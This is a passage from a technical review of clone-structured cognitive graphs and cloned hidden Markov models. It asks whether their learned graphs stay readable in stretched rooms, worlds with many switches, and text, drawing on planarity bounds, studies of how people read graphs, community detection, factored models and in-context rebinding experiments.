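$$r_n(i)=P(z_n=i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n,a_1,\ldots,a_{n-1}).$$

Its place field at location $g$ is the average of this activity over the set of steps $N_g$ at which the agent was really there:

$$F_i(g)=\frac{1}{|N_g|}\sum_{n\in N_g}r_n(i).$$

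The model can calculate the first quantity but not the second, because only the experimenter knows $N_g$. Raju and colleagues therefore argue that place fields are an overlay that the experimenter adds. On their account, a clone stands for the sequence of observations and actions that leads to a place, and the agent can navigate without working out its location.

To test this, they trained a model in a nine-by-nine room with a plain interior, then plotted its place fields in stretched versions of the room, using the same transition table. Some clones that had been active at one spot became active at two. Clone 161 did so when the room was stretched horizontally, and clone 748 did so when it was stretched vertically. Clone 314, which represented a place near the top-left corner, stayed active there in every room.

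In a nine-column room, a clone might represent the fourth column, three steps from the west wall and five from the east wall. In a room with 14 columns, an agent walking east from the west wall activates that clone after three steps, in column four. An agent walking west from the east wall activates it after five steps, in column nine. Raju and colleagues found this dependence on direction when they plotted the fields separately for each direction of travel. The left-hand peak was stronger when the agent moved right, and the right-hand peak was stronger when it moved left. They report that further training in the new room would reduce the effect, since the model would learn the room's dimensions.

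They also changed other environments after training:

| Change | Effect on place fields | Label that would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cue card in a circular room moved by 90 degrees | Fields rotated by 90 degrees | Position relative to the card |
| Barrier added to the circular room | Most fields disappeared, but one far from the barrier remained | None near the barrier |
| Landmark moved in a rectangular room | A second peak appeared at the same distance and direction from the landmark's new position | Position relative to the landmark or the walls |
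| Starting point moved on a straight track | Most fields moved with the start, and a few stayed fixed to the end | Steps from the start or to the end |

An auditor might label a state "north-east corner". That label would probably still be correct if the room were stretched, because the walls identify a corner so clearly. But if a card in that corner were the room's only landmark, moving the card to the south-east corner would move the state's place field there too. The label would then be wrong, because the state represents the corner with the card.

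The auditor could sometimes notice a change because the model's predictions would get worse. In the stretched room, the model sometimes expects a wall where the agent sees more floor. The schema experiments use the same kind of signal, a drop in the probability of the observations, to detect unfamiliar territory. But the predictions may not get worse when the card is rotated. The agent had a first-person view and no compass, so if only the card marked direction, every prediction would be as accurate as before and only the compass label would be wrong.

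For a CSCG, the argument about the overlay is convincing because the calculation of a clone's activity doesn't use positions. The place fields also changed in the stretched room although the table stayed the same, and they stayed the same in the four-room maze when the table changed. They are therefore an unreliable guide to the connections the model has learned. In a seminar abstract for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, George similarly warned against reading too much into place fields.

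Place labels can still be useful in the room where the model learned its map, because they usually identify the agent's position correctly there. Replacing them with "sequence contexts" would be difficult, since an enormous number of different walks can lead to the same state. A more practical label would describe how the state connects to something distinctive, such as "three steps east of the west wall". The auditor can check such a label against the graph, and after a change the label still describes what the model predicts, even when the prediction is wrong.

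### What the graph leaves out

The transition table contains no goals or values. The standard model has no preferences either, so Van de Maele and colleagues had to add them when they connected a CSCG to active inference. A high probability on an arrow may mean that the explorer often went that way, but it doesn't mean that the agent wants to go there.

Later work makes goals easier to read by storing them separately from the map. In the six-colour maze of Van de Maele and colleagues (2026), the agent has to visit four reward sites in a fixed order. One model holds the map, and another holds the cycle A, B, C, D. A separate table links each letter to a location. When the rewards move, the agent relearns only this table. In one test, a cycle learned from a single arrangement of rewards worked for 39 others.

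A person who had both graphs but not the linking table would know that B comes after A, but not where either is. With the table, they could predict the next destination and, in principle, redirect the agent by editing one entry. An agent without a reusable cycle learned a separate loop for each arrangement, which would be harder to read and edit. When two of the four rewards were at the same site, the second model needed two clones for that site so the agent could remember which reward came next.

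The graph also doesn't show how raw sensations become observations. To understand a state labelled "code 7", a person must know which images the perceptual network assigns to that code. In the digit worlds of Nikzad and colleagues, the network was fairly consistent. The remaining uncertainty about the code at a known place was between 0.09 and 0.18 nats, about what we would expect if 2% to 4% of images received one particular wrong code. But if the network gave two different objects the same code, the graph would not show that there were two, so a person would also have to check the network itself.

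Finally, the graph doesn't show how much evidence supports each arrow. If an action led to the same square both times the agent tried it, EM without a pseudocount gives that transition a probability of one. A Bayesian estimate that starts with success and failure equally likely would give 0.75, and would give 0.9995 after 2,000 successes in 2,000 attempts. George and colleagues suggest that active inference could supply this uncertainty, because it keeps a distribution over the parameters. Without changing the training method, researchers could also print the expected number of crossings beside each arrow, so a person planning a route could see which connections the agent had barely tested.

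## Does the graph stay readable in larger and richer worlds?

A world can grow by gaining more places or more things that change independently of place, such as doors, lamps and other people. A flat room with fifty thousand squares would give a huge but orderly map, while a small room with a few switches can give a graph that nobody could draw clearly.

### A room with ten switches

An invented example is a room of six by eight squares with ten independent switches, each controlling a lamp that the agent can see from only one square. To predict whether a lamp will be lit, the model must track the lamp's switch, so a correct graph needs a separate state for every combination of square and switch positions. That makes $48\times2^{10}=49{,}152$ states, and the transition table has about 2.4 billion possible entries for each action.

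Suppose the agent has ten extra actions, each of which flips a different switch from anywhere. A square in the room has 3.4 neighbours on average, and the flips add ten more, so the average state has about 13. A *planar* graph, one that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines, averages fewer than six neighbours per node, so some lines in a drawing of this graph must cross.

Even one switch makes crossings unavoidable. To return to its starting state, the agent has to undo every step with one in the opposite direction and every flip with another flip, so the graph has no loops with an odd number of steps. Such a graph can be drawn without crossings only if it has at most $2n-4$ connections between its $n$ nodes. With one switch, the room has 96 states and 212 connections, 24 over the limit. With ten switches, it has 329,728 connections and the limit is 98,300. Each connection over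 the limit adds at least one crossing, so every drawing has more than 231,000 crossings.

The graph would also take a very long time to learn, because the model would have to learn a step north with all the lamps off separately from the same step with one lamp on. If the agent tried each move from each state as often as it did in the four-colour room, it would have to take about 180 million steps.

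### Why some lines must be long

A flat page doesn't have enough space to keep every pair of connected states close together. Some of the lines between them must therefore be long, and crossings make long lines harder to follow than short ones.

Suppose any two states are at least one unit apart on the page. We can then draw a disc of radius ½ around each state without any discs overlapping. Pick any state and call the distance to the farthest other state $R$. All $n$ discs fit inside a larger disc of radius $R+\tfrac12$ around the chosen state, so their total area can't exceed the area of that disc:

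$$n\,\frac{\pi}{4}\le\pi\Bigl(R+\frac12\Bigr)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R\ge\frac{\sqrt n-1}{2}.$$

If the longest shortest path in the graph has $D$ steps, the agent can reach that farthest state in at most $D$ steps. Those steps have to cover a distance of at least $R$ on the page, so at least one of them has length

$$\ell\ge\frac{\sqrt n-1}{2D}.$$

The table applies this bound to several worlds. In the last two, each switch is on its own square, and the agent has to walk there to flip it. It may have to pass through all 48 squares and then walk another 12 steps to its goal, so the table uses an upper limit for $D$.

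| World | States | Longest shortest path | Some connection is at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room of 6 by 8 squares | 48 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Room of 222 by 222 squares | 49,284 | 442 | 0.25 |
| 6-by-8 room, ten switches | 49,152 | 22 | 5 |
| 6-by-8 room, twenty switches | 50,331,648 | 32 | 111 |
| Ten switches, each on its own square | 49,152 | At most 69 | 1.6 |
| Twenty switches, each on its own square | 50,331,648 | At most 79 | 45 |

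The bound for a square room stays at a quarter of a unit however large the room is, and a grid drawing makes every connection one unit long. The ten-switch room has about as many states as the 222-by-222 room, but far fewer steps separate them, because each switch doubles the number of states and adds only one step to the longest path. If the states were one centimetre apart, the twenty-switch drawing would have lines more than a metre long. The argument holds for any starting state, so these lines would not be confined to one corner.

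This is good evidence that the flatness of the test rooms made the published pictures readable. The bound applies to the correct graph, so better training or a better layout program can't remove it. English text may resemble the switches more than the flat room, because what comes next can depend on several facts from earlier in the passage.

### How large a graph can people read?

Crossings and long lines are a problem only if they make people misread the graph. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 graphs to 22 people with a background in computer science. For each graph, participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six connections per node. Participants could answer "unsure" instead of guessing.

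Participants failed to give the correct answer in more than half of the trials when graphs had 50 or more nodes with six connections per node, or more than 100 nodes with two connections per node. Physical signs of mental effort, including brain activity, increased with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up. Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and number of crossings, generally affected difficulty more than the length or straightness of the path.

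The plain 48-square room has 1.7 connections per node. Adding two switches that the agent can flip from anywhere would bring it to 192 states and 2.7 connections per node, which is already beyond the size at which most answers in the experiment were wrong. The ten-switch room has 6.7 connections per node. The comparison is rough because the experiment used a method that generates graphs with a few heavily connected hubs. A flat grid would be much easier to read, since a person can count rows and columns instead of tracing lines.

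Readers could also use the transition table itself. Researchers who study graph reading call such a table an *adjacency matrix* and compare it with the *node-link diagram*, the usual picture of dots and lines. The matrix has a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected, so it has no lines that could cross.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola) compared the two representations on seven tasks, using random graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Node-link diagrams were better for following connections in small, sparse graphs, while matrices were better for large, dense ones. Later accounts of the study disagree about whether matrices were also better for finding paths in large, dense graphs. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu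 and Kobourov, 2017) reports that they were better on every task in such graphs. Yoghourdjian and colleagues report that path finding was an exception, and that it was very difficult in matrices at any density.

Okoe and colleagues ran their own online comparison of node-link diagrams and matrices with 557 people. Their network had 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 connections between those that often appear in the same recipes. Participants could zoom, move nodes and highlight a node's connections. In ten tasks about how the nodes were connected, people were more accurate with the node-link diagram in five and with the matrix in two. With these tools, a drawing of a few hundred nodes can be more useful than a matrix, though this comparison doesn't show that people read either one well.

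Studies also disagree about the effect of size. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) found that people got better at finding paths as the number of nodes increased, in both matrices and node-link diagrams. They also did better when the graph had more links, possibly because extra links create shorter paths. Still, these results are a reason not to treat 50 or 100 nodes as a fixed human limit.

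There is little evidence on how readable very large drawings are. According to Yoghourdjian and colleagues, studies with hundreds or thousands of nodes let participants filter or combine nodes, so only a small part of the graph was on screen. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of 152 experiments on graph reading, found that 78% used graphs with a density below 10%. Apart from those on trivially small graphs, the experiments on much denser graphs mostly tested matrices or ways of merging and bundling lines.

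A matrix would help little with the switches, because matrices are mainly an advantage for dense graphs. In the ten-switch room, each state is connected to only about 13 of the other 49,151. At one pixel per entry, the matrix for a single action would fill more than 1,100 high-definition screens, and nearly all of it would be blank.

### Grouping states into rooms

A reader doesn't always need to see every state, so a large state graph could show each group of closely connected states as a single node. George and colleagues tested this on their largest connected maze, a four-by-four arrangement of 16 rooms.

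George and colleagues filled each room with random numbers from 1 to 12, allowing repeats, and joined the rooms with short bridges that all produced observation 13. The agent could not tell which room it was in from any single observation. The bridges also divided the maze into four larger areas, which they call hyper-rooms. They trained a CSCG with 520 states on random walks through the maze, and it learned to predict observations perfectly.

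They then applied Infomap, a *community detection* program that looks for groups of nodes a random walker would seldom leave, to the learned graph. A room with few exits is such a group, because the walker usually takes many steps to find a way out. Infomap divided some rooms into two or three groups, but no group included parts of two rooms. George and colleagues then replaced each group with a single node, ran the program again on this smaller graph, and found the four hyper-rooms.

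The clones were necessary for finding communities. In another test, George and colleagues used a graph with three communities in which many nodes produced the same observation. Infomap recovered all three from the CSCG's transition table. It failed when they gave it a table of how often observations followed one another over several steps, because that table combined all nodes that produced the same observation.

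The groups also made planning easier. The program first found a route through the hyper-rooms and rooms using Dijkstra's algorithm. It then removed all the other rooms from the graph and searched for the exact path in what remained. If there are $V$ groups of $M$ states, with $K$ connections between groups, and the route passes through $N_t$ groups, George and colleagues estimate the work as

$$O\Bigl(K+V\log V+N_t\bigl(\tfrac{M(M-1)}{2}+M\log M\bigr)\Bigr),$$

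compared with $O\bigl(K+MV\log MV+V\,\tfrac{M(M-1)}{2}\bigr)$ for a search of the whole graph. With 16 groups of 25 states and a route through four of them, the largest term falls from 4,800 to 1,200. This estimate assumes that every state in a group connects to every other, which exaggerates the work in a room where each square has at most four neighbours.

George and colleagues report that hierarchical planning took 25% fewer steps on average across ten mazes than searching the full maze, but it is unclear whether they counted steps in the search or in the route. The routes can't be shorter, because Dijkstra's algorithm already finds the shortest route in the full graph and the hierarchical plan is restricted to some of the rooms. Fewer search steps would make sense, but they use similar wording for route length. In a control test, they replaced the detected groups with ones that ignored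 room boundaries, and the planned routes were 35% longer than the hierarchical ones. This supports their claim that the detected groups were useful.

Grouping states makes it possible to draw at least an outline of a large graph. It also makes naming easier, since "the top-left room" is a better label than a list of state numbers. A person could predict which rooms a route will cross, provided the model plans with the same groups. If the model searches the full graph instead, it may choose a route through three small rooms over one through two large rooms, and a person couldn't tell why from the outline. Predicting the exact steps still requires opening each group and reading the states inside.

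*NodeTrix* (2007) uses a similar approach for social networks. It shows dense communities as small matrices and draws lines between them, so the reader can see both the outline and the details. In a CSCG, the groups could be drawn as small floor plans instead, which would suit rooms better than matrices.

But a maze with doorways is an easy case for grouping. In the ten-switch room, an agent choosing at random among the available moves would flip a switch on about three-quarters of its steps. A group of states that share one setting of the switches would be a poor community, because the agent would leave it almost immediately. The agent would stay longer in groups based on location, since it would cross between the left and right halves of the room only about once in 54 steps. But each half would contain every setting of the switches, so the outline would show where the agent was without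 showing which lamps were on.

### Separate graphs for place and task

When a world contains both a building and a task, researchers can give each its own graph, as in the W-maze model in *Bridging Cognitive Maps*. This saves more states as the number of rules grows. Each of the three rules in the W-maze has four stages, so a single graph might need up to 12 copies of every position and heading in the maze. Two separate graphs need only one copy of the maze and 12 states for the rules, plus any states for mistakes and changes of rule.

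*Bridging Cognitive Maps* calls this a "useful factorization" because learning a new rule in a familiar maze requires retraining only the upper model. The division also let the researchers see which rule the agent was following. They added up the probabilities of the four states belonging to each rule and plotted the three totals over time. When the rule changed, the agent missed some rewards, and then most of the probability moved to the new rule.

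The published pictures look tidier than the models. The main drawing of the one-rule model shows only the states that are active when the agent follows the rule correctly. A drawing of the complete upper graph shows many more, although the rule needs only four. The extra states record other sequences from training, when the agent chose its next corridor at random a quarter of the time. Both complete graphs also contain an artificial state that every other state points to. This clutter remained even after the researchers pruned the graphs with Viterbi decoding, the usual clean-up step.

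A person also has to know how the two graphs communicate. In one test, the researchers blocked the signal from the lower model to the upper one that it had reached a goal. The agent then kept choosing the centre corridor, although both graphs were unchanged. Someone could have predicted this from the two drawings only if they also knew that the upper model needs this signal before it chooses the next goal.

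The schema model from 2026 goes further by keeping the map and goal cycle separate and connecting them with a linking table. For one arrangement of goals, a single graph combining place and task might need 420 states, one for each of the maze's 105 locations at each of the four stages. Separate graphs need 109, with 105 for the map and four for the cycle. The difference grows with more arrangements. The rewards appear at the centres of four of the maze's nine wells, which allows 756 different cycles. An upper graph with a separate loop for each cycle would need 3,024 states, while the reusable cycle always needs four.

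Van de Maele and colleagues compared this model with agents whose upper graphs stored each arrangement separately. An agent trained on 20 of the 40 test arrangements took on average about 80 more steps to collect four rewards than the agents with a reusable cycle. An agent trained on all 40 took about 12 more, a difference that was not statistically significant, but it failed to learn three of the arrangements. Van de Maele and colleagues suggest it confused these with other arrangements. In this task, the agents with the smaller graph therefore also performed at least as well.

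One version of the model keeps several linking tables, chooses between them, and adds another if none explains the latest observations well enough. When old arrangements returned, this version reached good performance much faster than a version that had to learn a new table each time. But an auditor would need to know which table was active, since the same goal B can be in a different place in each one.

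Separate graphs help with all three tests when the task divides cleanly. Each graph is smaller and easier to draw, the linking table shows where each abstract goal is, and a person can predict the next goal before tracing a route to it. However, the researchers chose the division in both models. In the W-maze, they specified the corridor ends as the important places for the upper model. In the schema model, the upper level receives information only when the agent finds a reward, and its only action is to move to the next goal. Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge that their model has just one schema, so it can't choose between different kinds of task.

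### One small graph for each part of the world

A more radical division is to draw the room once, with 48 nodes, and each of the ten switches as a separate graph with two nodes, one for on and one for off. This *factored* model has $48+10\times2=68$ nodes. A person would normally draw it this way rather than draw all 49,152 combinations.

It can describe the same world because the room and the switches don't affect each other. If $g$ is the agent's square and $k_i$ is the position of switch $i$, the probability of the next combination under action $a$ is

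$$P(g',k_1',\ldots,k_{10}'\mid g,k_1,\ldots,k_{10},a)=P(g'\mid g,a)\prod_{i=1}^{10}P(k_i'\mid k_i,a).$$

For each action, the separate tables have $48^2+10\times2^2=2{,}344$ entries instead of 2.4 billion. The model would also need far less experience, because a step north would update the same small table whichever lamps were on.

A factored graph passes all three tests in this example. Someone can draw it on one page and give the nodes labels such as "fourth square in the top row" or "switch 3 on". They can predict what the agent will see by tracing its route through the room and tracking the switches separately.

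Real worlds rarely divide so neatly. If switch 3 locks a door, the arrow through the door needs the label "only when switch 3 is off". A few such labels would be manageable, but if every object in a building affected every other, the small graphs would need too many labels to be easy to follow.

Factoring would also change a basic feature of the CSCG, that each node has one fixed observation. This would no longer hold for a square with a lamp, which can look lit or dark. The model would have to combine the square's node in the room graph with the state of the switch to determine what the agent sees. The model's uncertainty about the square and the switches might also be linked. Suppose the agent sees a lit lamp but doesn't know whether it is beside lamp 3 or lamp 7. The switch for whichever lamp it is beside must be on, but showing separate probabilities for the agent's square and each switch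 would hide this link.

In principle, a program could find the parts after training. A theorem in graph theory guarantees that a connected graph divides into independent parts like these in only one way. For the ten-switch room, the program would find ten pairs of nodes, a line of six nodes for the rows and a line of eight for the columns, only 34 nodes in total. A person would probably still prefer to see the room as a grid. But the CSCG would first have to learn the full graph, which is the most demanding step, and even one missing connection could prevent an exact division.

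In the two-level clone models, the designers supplied such a division, so the models didn't discover it. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) offers related evidence from a neural network trained to summarise an agent's history as discrete codes. Some versions had four codes in parallel, so each could have represented a different aspect of the agent's situation. In the paper's rooms, one natural division was between row and column, because a step north or south changes only the row and a step east or west changes only the column.

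The parallel codes made training faster. In the flat rooms, for example, one version passed 98% accuracy after about 4,300 training steps, while the same network with a single code took 9,400. But Dedieu and colleagues found that the codes were highly redundant and didn't represent separate factors. The network was not a CSCG, and the rooms had no independent objects such as switches, so a clone model might still learn to factor its world. But the result suggests that giving a model several codes is not enough to make them represent different things.

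### Searching a graph that nobody can draw

A program can search a graph that is far too large for a person to read. The ten-switch graph has 49,152 states and about 660,000 one-way transitions that change the state, which is small for a computer. A shortest-path program could find a route between any two states without anyone drawing the rest of the graph.

The route itself is usually short enough to draw. Even the route between the two most distant states has only 22 steps, so a person could see it as a line of 23 states, each labelled with a square and the positions of the switches. To find out why the model didn't take another route, they could ask for the alternatives and draw those too.

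George and colleagues point out that the algorithm a CSCG uses for planning can also predict observations several steps ahead. If the agent's future actions are unknown, the algorithm can average over all the possibilities. These calculations are exact, and none requires retraining the model. Dedieu and colleagues run a separate shortest-path program on the maps they extract from their network, and their approach can also find routes that satisfy extra constraints.

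The graph has a finite number of states, so a program can check all of them instead of a sample. In the ten-switch room, it could plan a route to the door from each of the 49,152 states and list every plan that crosses a particular square. If the list were empty, the model would never plan to cross that square on its way to the door. This would be stronger evidence than a few hundred successful trials, but only about the model's plans. A mistake in the learned graph could still lead the agent somewhere unexpected.

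The auditor would still need to know what the states mean. The fixed emission table makes some questions easy to answer, such as whether a route passes through any clone of red. But "switch 3 is on" corresponds to 24,576 different states, and the model doesn't label them. Someone would have to find these states from their connections or from a record of the real switch positions. If they missed some, the search could find no problem only because it checked an incomplete set of states.

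Queries therefore don't help with drawing the whole graph, and they depend on the states already having names. They help most with prediction, but in a weaker sense than the original test, because a person who reads a route from the program's output knows what the model will do without having worked it out from a picture. If the goal changes slightly, that person may have no idea what to expect and would have to run the program again.

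Searching the full graph would also become impractical with 40 switches, because the room would have about 53 trillion states, too many to list in practice. The factored version would still have only 128 nodes. If the switches were independent, planning would be easy, because the agent could walk to its goal and flip each switch in the wrong position. If the switches locked doors, the order of the flips would matter, and the program might have to search through the combinations.

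## What do the graphs look like when they are learned from text?

Learning from text is the clearest published test of clone models outside spatial environments, because people don't know in advance what shape a graph learned from a book should have.

When a cloned hidden Markov model learns from text, each observation is a character or a word, and the only action is to move to the next one. A person can spell out a path by reading the letters on its states, without a record of true positions, but the letters don't show which context each clone stands for.

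Researchers who generate artificial text from a small hidden graph can compare the learned graph with the original. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses small hidden Markov models in this way, as simple models of natural text. Nobody knows the hidden graph behind a novel, if there is one, so researchers can score only how well a model predicts the novel's words. A good score doesn't show that the learned graph is correct or readable.

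### Words in a graph of letters

In 2019, Dedieu and colleagues trained cloned models on eight English texts. They reduced each text to 26 letters and the space, and used at most 750,000 characters for training. They replaced any word that occurred only once in the training data, or only in the test data, with the word "rare". This made the texts easier to predict, so the scores can be compared only with each other.

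Each model had 30,000 states, and letters that ended a greater variety of short sequences had more clones. The three competitors were n-grams, which predict from the last few characters; a sequence memoizer, which extends this idea to contexts of any length; and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent neural network that was then the standard choice for this task. The table gives bits per character, where lower is better.

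| Text | Training characters | Cloned model | N-grams | Sequence memoizer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's poems | 29,912 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| *Macbeth* | 79,646 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 118,931 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| *Hamlet* | 130,101 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| *Paradise Lost* | 382,942 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Book from the Calgary collection | 638,677 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
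| *Moby-Dick* | 750,000 | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| *War and Peace* | 750,000 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.62 |

The cloned model beat the LSTM on every text and the sequence memoizer on all but *War and Peace*. This surprised Dedieu and colleagues, who expected LSTMs to do better with more training data. The scores show that the cloned model could compete on single books in 2019, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on larger collections of text.

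The whole graph was much too large to read. Its transition table had 900 million entries. In the *Paradise Lost* model, about 99% of them could be set to zero without affecting performance, but that still left around nine million arrows, or 300 per state. Keeping only the transitions on a single decoded path through the text's 382,942 characters would leave at most 382,941. That could still mean 13 arrows per state, compared with at most four from a square in a room.

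Dedieu and colleagues therefore used Infomap, the program later used to find rooms in a maze, to divide the graph into communities, and published drawings of a few. Frequent short words and word parts each had their own community, while longer, rarer words were grouped together. One community included both "battle" and "rattle", although "rattle" never occurs in the training text. The model could produce "rattle" because "battle" shared a clone of t with words such as "grateful" and "generate", which contain "rat".

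This is a small success for readability. A person who knows English can recognise the words without being told what to look for, and can see from the arrows that the model will accept "rattle". But a community this small shows only spelling, not grammar or meaning. To predict the next word, a reader would have to follow arrows out of the community into the rest of the graph, which nobody has shown to be readable. The published communities are also selected examples, so we can't tell from them how many of the others were as clear.

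The graph captured some general patterns of spelling. Dedieu and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of words, then used Viterbi decoding to restore them. The model got 99% of the words right in passages from *Moby-Dick*, the book it had learned from. On common English words that it had never seen, accuracy fell from 74% for four-letter words to 22% for eight-letter words.

### Templates with replaceable words

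In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) argued that a CSCG is capable of in-context learning, which large language models are known for. This is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, such as reversing a list after seeing one example, without further training. They also argued that the CSCG's graph makes the mechanism easier to explain.

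Part of the explanation is that contexts can share clones. Suppose the training text contains "bread and butter" and "milk and honey". If both phrases pass through the same clone of "and", the model will also accept "bread and honey", but it won't if each phrase has its own clone. A drawing of the graph shows whether the phrases share a clone.

Sharing clones doesn't help with a word that the model has never seen. To handle new words, Swaminathan and colleagues treat part of the graph as a template, or schema, whose words can be replaced. A template for reversing three items might be a path that produces "[ A B C ] [ C B A ]". Its two states for A are clones, and all the clones of A together form a *slot*. *Rebinding* changes the symbol that a slot produces without changing the arrows. This is similar to reusing a room's graph in a new room, but rebinding changes only the observations that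 conflict with the old graph.

Suppose the prompt is "reverse the list / [ K M N ]", and K, M and N are all new to the model. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It adds a small constant to every entry in the emission table, so that an unfamiliar symbol doesn't make the prompt impossible.
2. For each position in the prompt, it computes the probability of every possible symbol, given all the other symbols in the prompt.
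3. It looks for *anchors*, where the actual symbol had a probability above a chosen threshold. Here these are the instruction and the brackets. The states that produce them stay as they are.
4. It looks for positions without an anchor where a different symbol had a probability above the threshold. The model expected A where it found K, so A's slot becomes available for rebinding, unless A is an anchor elsewhere in the prompt.
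5. It runs EM on the emissions of the available slots only, with the transition table fixed.

All the clones in a slot must produce the same symbol, so their counts have to be combined. If $C(i)$ is the slot of state $i$, and $R$ is the set of state and position pairs selected in step 4, the new probability that slot $s$ produces symbol $j$ is

$$E(s,j)=\frac{\sum_{(i,n)\in R,\;C(i)=s}\mathbf{1}[x_n=j]\,\gamma_n(i)}{\sum_{(i,n)\in R,\;C(i)=s}\gamma_n(i)}.$$

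Here $\gamma_n(i)$ is the probability that state $i$ was active at position $n$, as in ordinary training, and $\mathbf{1}[x_n=j]$ is 1 if the symbol at position $n$ was $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the slots for A, B and C now produce K, M and N. The program finds the most probable path through the prompt, then follows the strongest arrow from each state until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. The output is "[ N M K ]".

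The same procedure can identify a task from an example. Suppose the prompt has no instruction but contains "[ K M N ] [ N M K ]". The brackets alone are consistent with a reversal or a shift of every item by one place, forwards or backwards. Under the reversal template, each slot receives the same symbol twice. Under either shift template, two of the three slots receive two different symbols, so each of those symbols has a probability of one half. These two slots cover four positions, so the example is 16 times less probable than under reversal. If the three templates have separate slots and start out equally probable, reversal has a probability of 8/9 after one round.

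Because of rebinding, one drawing of a reversal template can explain what the model does with many different lists. But the symbols on the template's states are temporary, so to interpret the drawing correctly, a reader also needs to know which words the current prompt has put into the slots.

### Five concepts in artificial text

GINC is an artificial dataset that other researchers created to study in-context learning. Its text comes from five generators, called concepts, and each document uses only one of them. The concepts share a vocabulary, so a single word doesn't reveal which concept generated a document. Each concept is a factorial hidden Markov model, whose hidden state has several parts that change independently.

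Swaminathan and colleagues trained one model with 10 clones per word and another with 50. Each test prompt contained 0 to 64 complete example sequences, followed by one that lacked its last word, which the model had to predict. The table gives the range of accuracy across the numbers of examples, with 2,500 prompts for each setting.

| Length of each sequence | 10 clones per word | 50 clones per word |
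|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 35–51% | 44–53% |
| 5 words | 63–68% | 88–93% |
| 8 words | 68–70% | 97–98% |
| 10 words | 67–71% | 97–98% |

The larger model slightly outperformed the transformers and LSTMs from the original GINC study. Its scores rose a great deal with longer sequences but hardly at all with more examples. On ten-word sequences, it scored 97.5% with no examples and 97.8% with 64, so it was evidently recognising a familiar concept from the words it was given. Like the neural networks, it did poorly on five new concepts.

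In the plot of the larger model's graph, the clones form five clusters, one for each concept. Swaminathan and colleagues shaded the states by their probability as the model processed a prompt. After two words, the probability was spread widely, but by the tenth word it was concentrated in a small part of the graph.

A reader who knew nothing about the generators could probably count the five clusters but would find it harder to name them, because the words are arbitrary strings such as "o", "y" and "aj". The clusters are also the easiest structure to find, since the text changes concept only between documents. The plot doesn't show whether the model found the independent parts of each generator.

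Because the generators are known, Swaminathan and colleagues could have compared the learned transitions with the true ones, as Nikzad and colleagues did for rooms, but they report prediction accuracy instead. In 2019, the cloned model exactly recovered an artificial source with 24 states. That result is better evidence that a clone model can find the graph behind a sequence, though the graph was small enough to draw by hand.

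### Thirteen algorithms and five new words

GINC doesn't require rebinding, so Swaminathan and colleagues created another dataset, LIALT, that does. It covers nine operations on lists and four on small matrices, such as reversing a list or returning a matrix's diagonal. Each operation has five differently worded instructions, and each instruction appears in 20 demonstrations with ten worked examples each, for a total of 13,000 examples. The lists and matrices contain random two-letter symbols.

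Each of the two tests had 100 prompts, all with symbols absent from training. In one test, the prompts contained an instruction and an input. In the other, they contained a worked example and a second input, so the model had to infer the operation. Swaminathan and colleagues measured the model's size as the number of clones relative to the number of distinct contexts in which each symbol occurs.

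| Clones per distinct context | Correct with an instruction | Correct with an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |

These scores come from a single round of EM during rebinding, and further rounds made little difference. Simple operations needed fewer clones. Given an instruction, the model with 0.3 clones per context returned the second item of a list correctly 60% of the time but never reversed a list. One clone per context should be enough to separate all the contexts, so increasing the number from one to three probably helped because spare clones make training easier, as in the earlier experiments. The graph that worked best was also the largest, which is a problem for readability.

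The largest graph, drawn with the Kamada–Kawai layout, shows thirteen loosely connected clusters, one for each operation. A reader has a better chance of naming these clusters without knowing how the text was made, because the instructions are part of the graph. Swaminathan and colleagues also extracted the part that reverses lists and drew it separately. In principle, a reader could start at the states for "reverse the list" and follow the arrows to see what the model does next.

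The model's mistakes are the best argument for reading this graph. When asked to "flip the list" containing S, E and J, it returned S, S, E, E, J, J. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that the instruction's path led to the wrong operation, one that repeats every item. Someone who had traced that path beforehand could have predicted the mistake. In other cases the template itself was wrong. The model did worst at shifting the columns of a matrix, succeeding on 17% of the prompts with instructions, though each operation had only about eight prompts per test.

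In the last experiment, Swaminathan and colleagues trained a CSCG on PreCo, a large collection of natural English text with a preschool-level vocabulary, then replaced a familiar word in each of five sentences with one that the model had never seen. After reading that scientists "have n't found life on other terras yet", the model filled a gap in another sentence to give "seven other terras also go around the sun". It had put "terras" into the slot for "planets". Under the update rule, the new word replaces the old one in that slot, so the model hasn't learned that the two are synonyms.

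All five examples are sensible, but they are too few to show how often rebinding works in English. Swaminathan and colleagues give neither an overall score nor a drawing of this graph, so the only clear pictures of complete graphs come from artificial text with a few well-separated parts. In natural text, the evidence for readability is a handful of letter communities from 2019. These show that clones can form recognisable words outside a room, but they don't show that anyone could read a model of English.

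### Larger models of language

Most of the more recent work with clones does not use text. In 2026, Nikzad and colleagues worked with images, and Van de Maele and colleagues worked with navigation. The larger language experiments use hidden Markov models without the fixed emissions that define a clone model.

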